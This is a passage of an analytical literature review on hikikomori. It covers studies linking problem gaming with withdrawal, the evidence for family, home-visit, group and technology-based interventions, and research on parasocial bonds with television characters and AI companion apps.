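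The researchers analysed 875 participants aged 15 to 24 separately from 685 aged 25 to 29. In the younger group, people whose hikikomori symptoms rose above their usual level tended to have more depressive symptoms than usual six months later (p = 0.034). The path from gaming to later hikikomori symptoms was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.070). The researchers did not find the path from hikikomori to later gaming that compensation predicts, and they found no path in either direction between gaming and depression. They found no within-person paths in the older group.

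A p-value of 0.070 means that if gaming had no effect on withdrawal, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time, which is above the researchers' 5% threshold. In their results, they report no significant within-person path between gaming and hikikomori, but in their discussion they list gaming as a predictor of hikikomori symptoms in young people and suggest that preventing problem gaming may reduce withdrawal. The data do not support such strong wording, but they do not show that the effect is zero either. The estimate was 0.12 to 0.14, so a rise of one standard deviation in gaming symptoms was followed by a rise of about an eighth of a standard deviation in hikikomori symptoms.

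The evidence for a path from hikikomori to depression is weaker than its p-value suggests. Ye and colleagues tested six paths in each of two age groups. If the 12 tests were independent and there were no real effects, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one p-value of 0.034 or lower. Neither path was significant when the researchers analysed all 1,560 participants together. They also cite an earlier study of adults aged 20 to 64, which also used random intercepts and found that depression came before hikikomori behaviours.

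Dropout is the most serious problem. Only 601 people answered the second survey, and only 408 (26% of the original sample) answered the third. Those who left tended to be younger and male, with more gaming and hikikomori symptoms at the start. The researchers used a standard method that includes all available answers, even from people who left early. It assumes that the recorded answers are enough to account for who dropped out. That assumption fails if people stopped replying because they had become more withdrawn, and these are the people the study most needed to follow. The 408 who stayed to the end showed no significant within-person effects, although a weak effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

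### Playing to escape

Ye and colleagues found clearer evidence about people's usual symptom levels. At the start, they asked participants how often they played online games to avoid real-world problems. Those who did so more often had higher usual levels of gaming disorder, depression and hikikomori symptoms. Of all the factors they examined, only this one was related to all three conditions in both age groups. Unhappiness with family life, for example, was related to depression and hikikomori but had no clear relationship with gaming symptoms.

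Ye and colleagues read this as support for a common cause. Someone who deals with trouble by avoiding it may turn to games, stay away from people and become depressed, without any one of these causing the others. A student who plays for as many hours because he enjoys competing with his friends would be at less risk.

The finding is weaker than it looks. The gaming disorder questionnaire covers gaming to escape bad moods, so escapism and gaming disorder are partly the same measurement. A person who plays to avoid problems also presumably has problems to avoid, which is how compensation begins. The study measured escapism only once, so it can't distinguish a lasting habit of avoidance from a reaction to a bad year. The researchers also did not test whether extra gaming is followed by more withdrawal in people who play to escape than in people who play for fun.

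### Younger gamers in China

Two studies of Chinese pupils aged about 13 or 14 found effects in both directions. Both used models with random intercepts, collected data three times at six-month intervals, and kept most of their participants. Zheng and colleagues analysed 918 pupils, 93% of those who joined. Pupils whose gaming symptoms rose above their usual level reported more school refusal six months later, and a rise in school refusal came before a smaller rise in gaming symptoms. Hu and colleagues found a similar two-way relationship between gaming symptoms and loneliness among 1,332 pupils.

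The table shows these alongside the other results. The numbers are standardised paths, so 0.10 means that a rise of one standard deviation in one score is followed by a rise of 0.10 standard deviations in the other. Calaresi and colleagues' results come from the ordinary model, which mixes differences between pupils with changes within each pupil.

| Study | Age | Outcome besides gaming | Gaming symptoms, then outcome | Outcome, then gaming symptoms |
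|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | About 13 to 14 | School refusal | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Hu and colleagues | About 13 to 14 | Loneliness | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Calaresi and colleagues | 14 to 17 | Hikikomori behaviours | No effect found | Positive |
| Ye and colleagues | 15 to 24 | Hikikomori symptoms | 0.12 to 0.14 (p = 0.070) | No effect found |
| Ye and colleagues | 25 to 29 | Hikikomori symptoms | No effect found | No effect found |

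Zheng and colleagues' estimate for gaming is about the same size as the uncertain one from Hong Kong, but much more precise. It doesn't show that the Hong Kong study found a real effect but was too small to confirm it, because neither school refusal nor loneliness is the same as withdrawal. The school refusal questionnaire includes an item on how often pupils leave the house to do something fun when they are not in school, so a girl who skips lessons to go to the shopping centre with friends would score higher on it.

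The direction also differed between girls and boys. Zheng and colleagues found that a rise in school refusal came before a rise in gaming symptoms among girls (0.10 to 0.11), but found no such effect among boys. The path from gaming to school refusal was about twice as large for boys (0.15) as for girls (0.07). Hu and colleagues found that loneliness led to more gaming symptoms in both sexes, but more strongly in girls. Compensation may therefore be more common among girls of this age and displacement more common among boys, at least where school is concerned.

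Hu and colleagues also measured exercise, which gaming might displace. A rise in gaming symptoms came before a small fall in physical activity (−0.08), and a fall in activity came before a rise in loneliness (−0.13 for the later pair of waves). Multiplying the two gives about 0.01, compared with 0.18 for the path from gaming to loneliness, so if gaming makes these pupils lonelier, lost exercise is not the main reason.

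### Direction, age and motive

These studies do not support a single direction. There is fair evidence that in early adolescence, gaming problems and social difficulties each make the other slightly worse. The evidence on hikikomori symptoms is weaker and conflicting. The Italian study suggests that withdrawal comes first, while the Hong Kong study, if anything, suggests that gaming does. I would give neither study much weight on which comes first, because one used the wrong model and the other lost three-quarters of its participants. Stable differences between people, including a tendency to use games as an escape, explain more of the link than effects in either direction do.

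The effects seem to fade with age, but this is also uncertain. The studies of younger pupils measured different outcomes in different places, so their results may differ for reasons other than age. In the Hong Kong sample, Ye and colleagues found a significant effect at ages 15 to 24 and none at 25 to 29, but this does not show that the two groups differ. When they tested directly whether the paths changed with age, they found no significant change.

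These researchers all measured symptoms of problem gaming, such as losing control over it, and not simply time online. On the Hong Kong questionnaire, one item covers whether people keep playing even when it harms their relationships, so a person whose friendships are suffering can score higher on gaming disorder without playing more. The researchers also recruited pupils and active gamers from the general population, few of whom had spent six months shut in at home, so the results may not apply to people who have.

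*Exploring the Cognitive and Behavioral Risks and Maintenance Factors of Hikikomori* (MacLellan and Takano, 2026) describes a study design that comes closer to measuring time online itself. At least 84 adults in Japan, with high or low hikikomori scores, answer five short surveys a day for two weeks. They report how many minutes they have just spent online, what they did there, and whether they have had contact with anyone in person or online. The researchers can then test whether a person is less likely to see someone after a few hours online than after a few hours offline. The study is too short to show how anyone came to spend a year indoors, but it could detect brief effects that surveys six months apart would miss.

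## What helps withdrawn people return to social life?

The 22-year-old may now be staying home for a different reason than the one that first kept him away from his lectures. On the morning of a seminar, he dreads having to explain where he has been. When he decides not to go, the dread lifts, and that relief makes him more likely to stay in bed the following week. Meanwhile he gets out of practice at talking to people, his friends stop inviting him, and he has a longer absence to explain. Anyone who wants to help him has to interrupt this cycle somewhere.

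### How much of the avoidance cycle is tested?

The idea that relief rewards avoidance comes from research on anxiety, and applying it to hikikomori is mostly inference. Some formerly withdrawn people in Hong Kong remembered their social skills fading, but such memories are weaker evidence than measurements would be. Withdrawn people plausibly lose invitations too, but this is largely assumed.

The Japanese diary study by MacLellan and Takano tests whether people who enjoy company more than they expected one day have higher expectations the next morning, and whether this effect is weaker in people with more hikikomori symptoms. Participants rate how much they expect to enjoy seeing people and how much they did enjoy it. If the effect is weaker in that group, one good outing would do little for them. MacLellan and Takano expected results by the end of summer 2026.

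Fear may not fully explain withdrawal, however. *An examination of the potential benefits of expert guided physical activity* describes hikikomori as a more lasting disengagement than social phobia, in which people stop avoiding others once treatment reduces their fear. That description fits a patient in *Investigating the Overlap of Hikikomori and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, who still spent hours a day at home with video games and manga after medication and therapy eased her anxiety. But in *Successful remote treatment of a client with Hikikomori using internet-delivered cognitive therapy*, Sakai, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2024) describe a client whose social anxiety and social behaviour both improved. Two patients are too few to show which outcome is typical, but the first is a reason not to treat lower anxiety as proof that someone has returned to social life.

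### The usual sequence of support

Help usually begins with the parents, because withdrawn people seldom ask for it. *Development of 5-day hikikomori intervention program for family members* (Kubo, Urata and colleagues, 2020) cites older Japanese figures in which a parent or other relative was the first to seek help in 72.2% of cases, and the withdrawn person in only 6.6%. People took 4.4 years on average to start using support.

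The Japanese health ministry's 2010 guidelines set out four steps, starting with the family. Services in Japan and Hong Kong vary, but the full path looks roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Parents learn to listen, criticise less and notice small improvements | Less tension at home |
| First contact | A worker writes, visits or joins an online game | Contact stops feeling like a threat |
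| Individual support | Therapy, treatment of other disorders, practice in conversation | Less fear, better skills |
| Small group | Shared activities with a few other people | Regular company outside the family |
| School or work | Study, job training or employment | A role outside the home |

Parents often learn functional analysis, which means working out what happens just before and after a problem behaviour. Suppose a father criticises his son, the son shouts, and the father backs away. The shouting ended the criticism, so the son has a reason to shout again, and the father has a reason to keep away. The father can change the sequence at its start by saying something calm and specific instead, such as a request for help with the shopping.

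Workers try to ask almost nothing of withdrawn people at first contact. *Reaching hidden youth in Singapore through the Hidden Youth Intervention Program* (2023) describes a programme that draws on Japanese and Hong Kong models. Its social workers tell parents that engaging a young person may take up to 12 months. They write letters, deliver favourite foods and keep visiting when nobody answers. They meet some of the most isolated young people through online games. In one activity, the loser of a game had to go outside and smell the neighbour's shoes. The workers avoid talking about school or work.

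Psychologists wait until the young person is comfortable with the social worker and with regular activities before teaching skills such as questioning anxious thoughts and gradually facing feared situations. The programme worked with 25 young people in its first two years. Its staff report less withdrawal and more participation in school or work, especially among those in the final stage, but they had no quantitative outcome data. Those who reached that stage were also presumably already doing well.

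In its *Hikikomori Support Handbook*, Japan's health ministry (2025) similarly advises workers not to visit against the person's wishes and to start with yes-or-no questions. Asking "What do you want to do from now on?" too early can make someone more guarded, because the future is often what worries them most. The ministry does not expect everyone to go through every step, and some cases involve work with the family alone. In Hong Kong, a common approach is to offer therapy first to the most withdrawn and to start others with educational or social activities.

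### What training parents has achieved

Kubo's team has tested parent training three times, and the results became less encouraging as the study design improved. In the 2020 study, 21 parents took a course of five weekly classes followed by monthly meetings, and 20 of them attended all five classes. Parents felt better able to approach a withdrawn person and reported less stigma about mental illness.

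The summary of that study also mentions improved social participation, but scores didn't change on either of the two scales that measured it. Of the 17 parents who said at the start that their child was hikikomori, 15 still said so at the end. The study had no comparison group, so the other two children might have improved anyway.

A shorter version had more promising results. Kubo, Urata and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a 3‐Day Intervention Program for Family Members of Hikikomori Sufferers*, studied 23 parents, again without a comparison group. Six of the 20 withdrawn people began to take part in social activities or use support, but the parents' confidence fell.

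The team then tested the three-day programme in a randomised trial, reported in *3-day intervention program for family members of hikikomori sufferers* (Kubo, Urata and colleagues, 2023). They assigned 14 parents to the classes plus their usual support and 15 to usual support alone. They had planned for 80 parents, but the pandemic stopped recruitment. The withdrawn sons and daughters were in their mid-thirties on average and had been at home for about 10 to 14 years.

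The classes did not improve parents' perceived skill, which was the main outcome. After six months, two of the 12 withdrawn people in the programme group had started work or begun using support, compared with one of 13 in the other group. The number who went outside hardly changed in either group. Nearly all the parents stayed in the study, so dropout does not explain the weak result.

Some outcomes got worse in the programme group. The number of withdrawn people who avoided talking with their family rose from four to seven of 12, while it fell from four to two of 13 in the comparison group. Parents in the programme group also reported more aggressive behaviour. Kubo and colleagues suggest that some parents approached their children too hastily, and note that this version had no follow-up meetings. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers tracked 34 measures in a very small sample,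 so a few differences would appear by chance. The trial is too small to show that parent training fails or does harm, but it does show that the six successes in the earlier study prove little without a comparison group.

An older controlled study summarised in the 2020 paper also had mixed results. After their parents attended 12 group sessions, withdrawn people became more active, but their obsessive-compulsive behaviour got worse.

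### Visits, groups and clinics

The evidence for home visits comes from before-and-after reports. *Home visitation program for detecting, evaluating and treating socially withdrawn youth* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2013) followed 41 withdrawn young people in South Korea, with an average age of 15. After an average of 2.8 therapy sessions, 68.3% had improved somewhat in everyday functioning and social activities. The study also surveyed 248 ordinary pupils but had no group of withdrawn young people who went without visits. Clinics and mental health centres tend to refer people when things are at their worst, so some would have improved without help.

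Japanese results were more modest. Kondo, Sakai and colleagues (2008), in *Home visits for social withdrawal cases in community mental health*, surveyed public health and child welfare offices about 54 cases and found some improvement in 22 of them (40.7%). Typical examples were a young person agreeing to go to a clinic or becoming less violent at home. Both matter, and agreeing to go to a clinic is the right goal for an early visit, but neither means the person had more friends or saw them more often.

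Some visitors are not clinicians. New Start, a Japanese organisation, has volunteers called "rental sisters" who chat with withdrawn people through the bedroom door (World Economic Forum, 2018). A photographer who visited a New Start centre said they usually take one to two years to coax someone out. This is an observer's impression, and it does not include a count of the people who never came out.

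Wong, Wan and colleagues report that young people who took part in a group programme in Hong Kong gained self-esteem, felt more employable and became less socially anxious. The programme included sessions with animals, which did not add significantly to these gains but seemed to attract young people to enrol. The animals may have been useful for first contact, with the benefits coming from the rest of the programme.

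*The Characteristics and Social Functioning of Pathological Social Withdrawal, "Hikikomori"* found that only about 40% of hikikomori patients were still attending a clinic regularly at the end of the one-year study. Patients who came to the first appointment in person were more likely to keep coming, as were those supported by nurses or psychiatric social workers. But patients who came in person may have been less withdrawn to begin with, and staff may have given more support to patients who were already doing well.

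*Hikikomori (Severe Social Withdrawal) in Italian Adolescents* reports that most of the patients whom clinicians followed up improved moderately, but the sample was small. The patients were also adolescents whose relatives brought them to appointments, so their outcomes are a poor guide to how a 40-year-old man who has been at home for a decade would fare.

The evidence for several individual treatments consists only of case reports, including the internet therapy that Sakai and colleagues used and the guided exercise that two people tried. *Morita Therapy-Based Nursing Support for Socially Withdrawn Japanese Youth (Hikikomori)* (2026) adds a report on one patient, who had a fear connected with gaze. Case reports can suggest treatments worth trying, but clinicians are more likely to write up a success than a case in which the patient dropped out.

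### Games, online communities and virtual reality

Technology could make the first contact easier, but it should be judged by whether the person then sees more people or only uses the technology more. AI companions should be judged the same way.

Psychiatrists who study hikikomori suggested that Pokémon GO might motivate people to leave the house, because players have to walk to real places to catch virtual creatures. *Hikikomori: A Scientometric Review of 20 Years of Research* (2023) traces this idea through the literature and still calls for research on whether it works.

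The encouraging findings are mostly about people who aren't withdrawn. The review cites a study in which ordinary Pokémon Go players became more physically active. *Playing Pokemon Go* links the game to more social interaction, again among ordinary players. In *Young Adults' Perspectives on the Implications of an Augmented Reality Mobile Game*, most of the players interviewed thought the game could bring withdrawn people out of their shells, but they were giving an opinion about others. A withdrawn person who walked to the park every night to catch Pokémon might still not speak to anyone there.

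Withdrawn people may like games they can play at home, but these games don't require them to go out. *Extreme social isolation risk is associated with story-driven, strategic and cooperative-first gameplay preferences* (2026) discusses games as a possible treatment, while noting the link between hikikomori and problem gaming. People at higher risk of isolation tended to prefer cooperative play. But in *Social marginalization risk and its negative association with socialising preferences* (2026), Japanese gamers at higher risk of marginalisation were less interested in socialising through games. The two results are compatible because players can defeat a monster together without getting to know each other. A shared task might be an easier start than a chat room, though neither result shows that it leads to friendship.

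Online communities lead more directly to human contact because members talk to other people. Gavin and colleagues, in *Pathological and non-pathological hikikomori*, summarise work by Park and Yap on how withdrawn people use these communities. Some tell their stories anonymously, reply to others, find peers and learn skills, and the relationships they form may later continue offline. Park and Yap explain how this could happen but do not establish how often it does.

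Withdrawn people do not necessarily prefer online treatment. Wong, Wan and colleagues cite a study of 36 withdrawn men in several countries who consistently preferred in-person treatment to psychiatry by video. In 2019, Wong, Wan and colleagues considered the value of online treatment unclear. The Singapore team was more positive in 2023 and cited research in which online counselling reduced withdrawal, but its own programme did not test this.

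Few recent virtual reality projects have involved people who are shut in at home. Hokkaido University describes a programme, available since February 2024, that trains relatives by showing them a family scene from their own point of view and then from their child's. In *Metaverse-Based Psychiatric Consultation*, a 2026 feasibility study, people aged 16 to 25 used avatars and headsets to consult psychiatrists. They did this in a meeting room on a university campus, so anyone who could not leave home could not have taken part.

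*Exploring VR in municipal mental health services* (2025) comes closest to measuring social life, although its few participants were socially inactive users of a mental health service, not hikikomori patients. They practised situations such as small talk and entering a café in VR. Staff thought one participant became more active and took more initiative with other people, while another stopped attending. The first participant's progress is the right kind of outcome, but one person's improvement is weak evidence.

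### Company without pressure to return

Most of these programmes assume that a withdrawn person should eventually go back to school, work or a social circle. In its 2025 handbook, Japan's health ministry rejects that as the only goal. It wants people to decide for themselves how to live and relate to society. The ministry calls this *jiritsu*, and specifies that it means the word for self-determination, not the word for self-reliance that is pronounced the same way. Work and social participation can be part of the process.

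The ministry's argument is partly practical. Many people withdraw after experiences that damaged their self-respect, and telling them to go out and get a job can hurt them again. Some then avoid the support worker, and sometimes the parent who asked for help. The increase in avoided conversations in Kubo's trial is weak evidence for this warning.

Tajan, a clinical psychologist at Kyoto University, argues that withdrawal can express distress and can be an effective, passive way to resist the pressures of Japanese schools and society. If he is right, a programme that returns someone to the same pressures may end the withdrawal without addressing its cause.

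Many withdrawn people do not want to be left alone. The Japan Times' *Japan needs to rethink how it helps hikikomori* (2025) describes middle-aged people who have been isolated for a decade or more, many of whom want to work and see other people but do not know how to start. A friendly visitor who never mentions anything beyond the next visit would be pleasant company but would do little to help them start.

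The ministry's position allows workers to accept someone's withdrawal and still try to keep in contact. The ministry notes that people who make their own decisions often choose work or some other form of participation. It also tells workers to approach people who have stopped looking after their health, even though this may feel intrusive.

The disagreement arises partly because the two sides have different people in mind. The translator who works happily from her flat needs no next step, while the 22-year-old probably does but may refuse it if it comes too soon. Wong, Wan and colleagues think the best time to intervene is after about three months, when the first relief has faded, but before people settle into a new identity, which typically happens after two years. This timing is a proposal, not an established finding, and rests partly on a single Hong Kong study.

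The evidence seems to favour an undemanding first contact that leads to a next step, but none of these trials tested this approach directly. To test it, researchers would have to give withdrawn people the same friendly contact and randomly vary whether it came with an optional introduction to a group or another person. They would then count later contact with people outside the programme and ask whether participants wanted that contact. Another outcome worth recording, based on the ministry's handbook, is whether someone who is still withdrawn can now ask for help when something goes wrong.

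## Do one-sided bonds with media figures replace human ties?

A television host asks even less of a withdrawn person than a visitor who chats through the bedroom door, because the visitor hopes the person will come out one day, while the programme airs on schedule whatever the viewer does. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how people become attached to such figures and whether the attachment replaces friends.

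### Horton and Wohl's performers

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl named these attachments in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, a 1956 essay in the journal *Psychiatry*. Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’* quotes their central observation that radio, television and film "give the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer". Hosts worked hard to create this illusion, chatting to the camera as if to one person and treating the studio crew as old friends. The essay's most extreme example is *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme whose host spoke to male listeners as if she were alone with each of them, and thousands of them wrote to propose marriage.

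AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* points out that Horton and Wohl watched and listened to programmes but ran no experiments. Their essay is therefore good evidence of how performers invited attachment, but not of how that attachment affected anyone's friendships.

They wrote about both parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships, which later researchers separated more strictly. A parasocial interaction happens during the programme, as when a viewer says good evening back to the newsreader. A parasocial relationship continues after the programme ends, so the viewer might worry on the way to work about the newsreader's cough.

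*Exploring everyday media use* suggests that viewers' interactions with media figures while watching depend on different things than their lasting relationships with those figures. The researchers tracked the viewing of 95 people and surveyed them before and after they watched. Viewers interacted more or less with the people on screen depending on whether they wanted company or escape, how closely they watched and what else they were doing. None of these affected their lasting relationships with the same figures. Measuring how absorbed someone is on one evening may therefore reveal little about the bond.

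Horton and Wohl thought it natural for isolated people to look for company wherever they could find it. They expected most viewers to have parasocial relationships alongside an ordinary social life, and considered the bond pathological only when it replaced that life or when someone believed, against all the evidence, that the performer returned it. Like the psychiatrists who later defined hikikomori, they did not treat an unusual way of spending time as harmful in itself.

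### Are lonely people more attached?

If people use media figures to make up for missing friends, lonelier people should have stronger parasocial bonds. Rubin, Perse and Powell tested this in *Loneliness, Parasocial Interaction, and Local Television News Viewing* (1985) and found no significant relationship between viewers' loneliness and their bond with a favourite newscaster.

More recently, *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds* (Murray, Gabriel, Lamarche and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 691 undergraduates just before the pandemic. Students who felt lonelier and more disconnected usually spent more time on favourite programmes, books, films and celebrities, but the correlation was weak (0.19), so disconnection accounts for about 4% of the variation in time spent. Time spent is also not quite the same thing as attachment. Students who usually spent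 more time with friends, partners and family also spent more time with these favourites (0.18). If favourites were replacing people on a large scale, that second correlation should have been negative.

The students who turned to their favourites most were not the isolated ones. Among students who had seen a lot of close friends and family that week, those who felt more disconnected spent more time with favourites. Among students who had seen little of them, those who felt more disconnected spent slightly less time with favourites, though that result could easily be chance (p = 0.062). The pattern fits a student who eats with flatmates every night and still feels alone better than one who never leaves his room.

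Murray and colleagues explain this as a search for safety. Someone who feels rejected would normally keep away from people for a while, but may live with the people they want to avoid. A favourite character offers them company without the risk of rejection.

They tested the same idea with diaries from 2,794 adults in the United States and Britain during the first six months of the pandemic. Each day, participants rated how hurt or rejected they had felt by people they knew, from 0 to 6, and reported how long they had spent with other people and with favourite media. They spent more time with their favourite media the day after they had both felt more hurt than usual and spent more time than usual with others.

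The effect was tiny. Even after a day with more company than usual, going from no hurt to the top of the scale predicted a rise in favourite media of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Murray and colleagues preregistered the analysis for students but not this one. They also do not know whether the people who hurt participants were the same people participants spent the day with.

Another explanation is that people who have had a bad day want a distraction. Murray and colleagues checked whether bad days also led people to spend more time on the news, found no significant effect, and took this as a sign that people were seeking safety. But the estimates were 0.019 for favourite media and 0.013 for news, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error, so the data don't show whether people wanted safe company or a distraction.

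### Thinking about a favourite programme

*Social Surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on whether a media figure relieves the feeling of rejection. A social surrogate, such as a television character or a familiar novel, gives a person part of the feeling of company when no one else is there.

They began by asking 701 undergraduates what they did when lonely. According to the University at Buffalo, where two of the three researchers worked, the students reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely and feeling less lonely as they watched. That is only what students believed about themselves, so the other three studies used experiments:

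| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Wrote an essay that did or did not stir up the need to belong, then described a programme | Those whose need was stirred up wrote at greater length about a favourite programme, but not about other programmes |
| 116 | Thought about a threat to a close relationship and about a programme | A favourite programme protected their mood and self-esteem and kept them from feeling more rejected, but other programmes did not |
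| 222 | Wrote about a favourite programme, whatever happened to be on, or an academic success | Those who wrote about a favourite had fewer thoughts of rejection |

The comparison with other programmes is the best part of the design because it shows that television in general does not explain the benefit. However, people may gain from the characters' company or just from thinking about something they love. The last experiment partly separates these explanations, since an academic success is also pleasant to remember but involves no imaginary company. OnFiction (2009), a blog about the psychology of fiction, praised the researchers for reaching one conclusion by several methods.

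However, the samples were small. Even if the 116 participants had been split into just two groups, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about half a standard deviation or larger. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size. Derrick and colleagues called their results "provocative preliminary evidence".

The experiments also measured feelings over a few minutes. A student who feels better after writing about *Friends* might call the person she argued with, or might decide the call can wait. The experiments do not show which she would do, so they are much better evidence that surrogates comfort people than that surrogates replace people.

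### Later tests with games and music

A University of Delaware dissertation tried the same approach with video games and found no benefit. In Sunami's *Can Recalling A Game with Social Surrogates Replenish Belonging*, players spent three minutes writing about a time when someone close had rejected them, then wrote about a game they enjoyed. Half wrote about a role-playing game with a story and characters, and half about a game with neither, such as Tetris. The analysis included 359 people.

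Afterwards, the two groups reported almost the same sense of belonging, at 6.37 for the role-playing group and 6.27 for the other. The difference was 0.05 standard deviations (90% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.23), and Sunami had decided in advance that anything under 0.35 was too small to matter. A lack of bonds with the characters does not explain this result, because 89% of those who wrote about a role-playing game reported one.

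But the experiment may have measured belonging too late. Players who wrote about Tetris and similar games scored 6.18 at the start and 6.27 at the end, so they had already got over the rejection essay without help from any character, and there was no lost belonging left for a surrogate to restore. A favourite character might still speed up recovery in the first minute or two, but that would be a much more modest claim than the original.

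Sunami then built a game for an experiment described in *Can Playing a Single-Player Video Game Replenish Belonging via Parasocial Relationships*. After the same rejection essay, 344 students played it for about half an hour. Some had a companion named Sashu, who guided them and healed them in battle, and others played without her. Sashu did not affect their sense of belonging, but she also did not affect whether players reported a bond with a character, so the experiment did not really test what such a bond does.

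Half an hour with a helpful character did not create a relationship, so an experiment that gives people an unfamiliar chatbot for one session may not create one either.

Neither study repeats the original, which used television. In the dissertation's *General Discussion*, Sunami suggests that surrogates may work better in books and television than in games. By contrast, *Thank You for the Music* (Paravati, Naidu and Gabriel, 2026) reports one correlational study and one experiment in which music gave people social benefits after a social threat. Gabriel also worked on the 2009 paper, so this is not an independent confirmation. The comforting effect is plausible, but its size is unknown, and it may be too brief to matter much.

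### Does a snack spoil the appetite?

A person who cannot see friends may reread an old letter or look at photographs of them. *Social Snacking and Shielding*, a 2005 chapter by Gardner, Pickett and Knowles, compares this to snacking between meals, because it eases the need for company without satisfying it.

Reminders of a person may work like a snack, which can either keep someone going until dinner or reduce their appetite for it. A woman who looks through photographs of her sister might feel well enough to visit at the weekend, or might no longer feel any need to go. To find out which, researchers would have to record whether she visits.

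The surrogate experiments did not measure this, but Murray and colleagues' student survey offers some clues. It covered time spent on old pictures, keepsakes and social networking sites, which is close to what Gardner and colleagues had in mind. Students who had done more of this in the past week had also seen more of their friends and family (a correlation of 0.24). We would expect a negative correlation if these activities reduced the desire for company, though people with more friends also have more photographs to look at.

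The diaries are better evidence because they let researchers compare the same person on different days. On days when participants spent more time than usual with favourite media, they also spent very slightly more time with other people in person (0.07). A day off work would raise both, and many people watch television with their families. Murray and colleagues also tested whether time with favourite media changed how much company people sought the day after they were hurt, and found no significant effect.

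In a further analysis, people who saw less of others than usual did not feel more hurt if they had spent more time with their favourite media figures. This fits the idea that such bonds help sustain people between social contacts. These findings do not settle whether the bonds replace human ties, because lockdowns restricted whom participants could visit, and a friendship can fade too slowly to show up in a diary of about ten days. Still, nobody in this research has shown that a symbolic reminder of company reduces later effort to see people.

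One-sided bonds with media figures might not replace close relationships if the two meet different needs. Gabriel and Schneider (2024) argue in *The Need for Social Embeddedness* that people need to feel part of a wider social world, and that this need is separate from their need for close relationships. On their account, following a celebrity helps meet the first need, as do talking to strangers and being in a crowd, while friends, partners and family meet the second. If so, someone who spends the evening reading about a singer would be just as keen to see her best friend.

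This argument is less reassuring about AI companions. A user who tells a chatbot about a divorce and asks what to do next wants individual advice rather than a crowd, so the conversation competes with one they could have had with a friend. If Gabriel and Schneider are right, the lack of evidence that celebrities replace friends is a poor reason to expect that chatbots won't.

### When a figure disappears

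People miss media figures. Levy found in 1979 that some American viewers were sad when their local newscaster was ill or on holiday. Eyal and Cohen studied a more permanent loss in *When Good Friends Say Goodbye* (2006), a survey of 279 students after the last episode of *Friends*. The strength of a student's bond with a favourite character best predicted distress. Lonelier students were also more distressed.

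Cohen's *Parasocial Break-Up from Favorite Television Characters* (2004) asked 381 Israeli adults how they would feel if a favourite character went off the air. Those with an anxious attachment style, who tend to worry that people close to them will leave, expected to be the most upset. People often misjudge how they will feel, so this is weaker evidence about grief than the *Friends* survey. Both studies show that the bonds matter to viewers, but not that they had replaced human ties, since a person with many friends can be sorry to see a series end.

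Users of companion apps have felt similar losses, sometimes while the app was still available. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual, and this feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. In further studies, users of AI companions said they felt closer to the companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than other products they owned.

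*Deletion, Departure, Death* (Banks, 2024) surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in 2023. Some grieved as they would for a person, while others were fairly indifferent. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

These studies asked different questions from the television research, so they can't establish that losing a chatbot hurts more. They also drew on people who cared enough to take part, which would leave out those who quickly lost interest in Soulmate and deleted it. The comparison with a best friend needs particular caution, since a user might feel closest to a companion because it has displaced friends or because the user never had a close friend.

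The shutdown of a companion app gives researchers an unusual chance to separate these explanations. If companions take time from people, some users should see more of their friends after the app closes, whereas users who had nobody else should mostly be lonelier. Researchers could have asked users how often they saw people before the closure and again three months later, but these studies concentrated on grief.

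### Is a bond with a chatbot parasocial?

Researchers disagree about whether the word "parasocial" still applies to chatbots. In *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, Schramm calls parasocial interaction one-sided because the performer's actions reach the viewer but the viewer's reactions cannot reach the performer. Interaction with a chatbot is not one-sided in this sense, because the chatbot responds to what the user types and will probably apologize if the user types "that hurt".

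Game researchers had a similar argument earlier. Sunami notes that a player's attachment to the character they control may not count as parasocial, because the player changes the character's behaviour and is affected by it in turn. By that reasoning, a user's bond with a companion whose personality they have written is even less like a viewer's bond with a newsreader. Shaqeel (2025), in *AI Companionship I*, calls the bond "pseudosocial" instead.

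Others still use the older term, "parasocial". Maeda and Quan-Haase argue in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (2024) that chatbots' human-like features, such as calling themselves "I", encourage users to see a social relationship where there isn't one. Horton and Wohl's 1956 essay supports this use of the term in one respect, because it was about an illusion of intimacy, and a machine that answers can create a much more convincing illusion than a newsreader can.

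The two camps apply different tests, and an interactive bond can still be one-sided in affection. One camp asks whether the user's words change what the figure does, as they plainly do with a chatbot. The other asks whether the figure knows the user and cares about them in return, which a warm reply does not establish.

Calling a chatbot bond parasocial matters mainly because people may then assume that the mostly reassuring results about television apply to it too, even though those results concern bonds with people on screen who could not reply.

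### Reply, memory and the company behind the character

The comparison is easier to assess one feature at a time:

| Feature | Television character | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Has the same words for every viewer | Answers what this user has just written |
| Memory | Knows nothing about the viewer | Can bring up earlier conversations |
| Apparent need | Seldom asks a viewer to stay | May say it is sad that the user is leaving |
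| Exclusivity | Belongs to everyone who watches | Usually talks to one person in private |
| Outside control | Writers can end the story, but old episodes remain | A company can change or withdraw the character overnight |

Because an AI companion replies and remembers, it could be a better substitute for a friend than a television character is, or better at encouraging the user to call a friend. Shaqeel describes a survey of almost 3,000 people in which 21% of those who had chatted with an AI as a romantic partner preferred communicating with AI to communicating with a real person. Most of this unusually involved group did not, and preferring AI does not necessarily mean seeing friends less.

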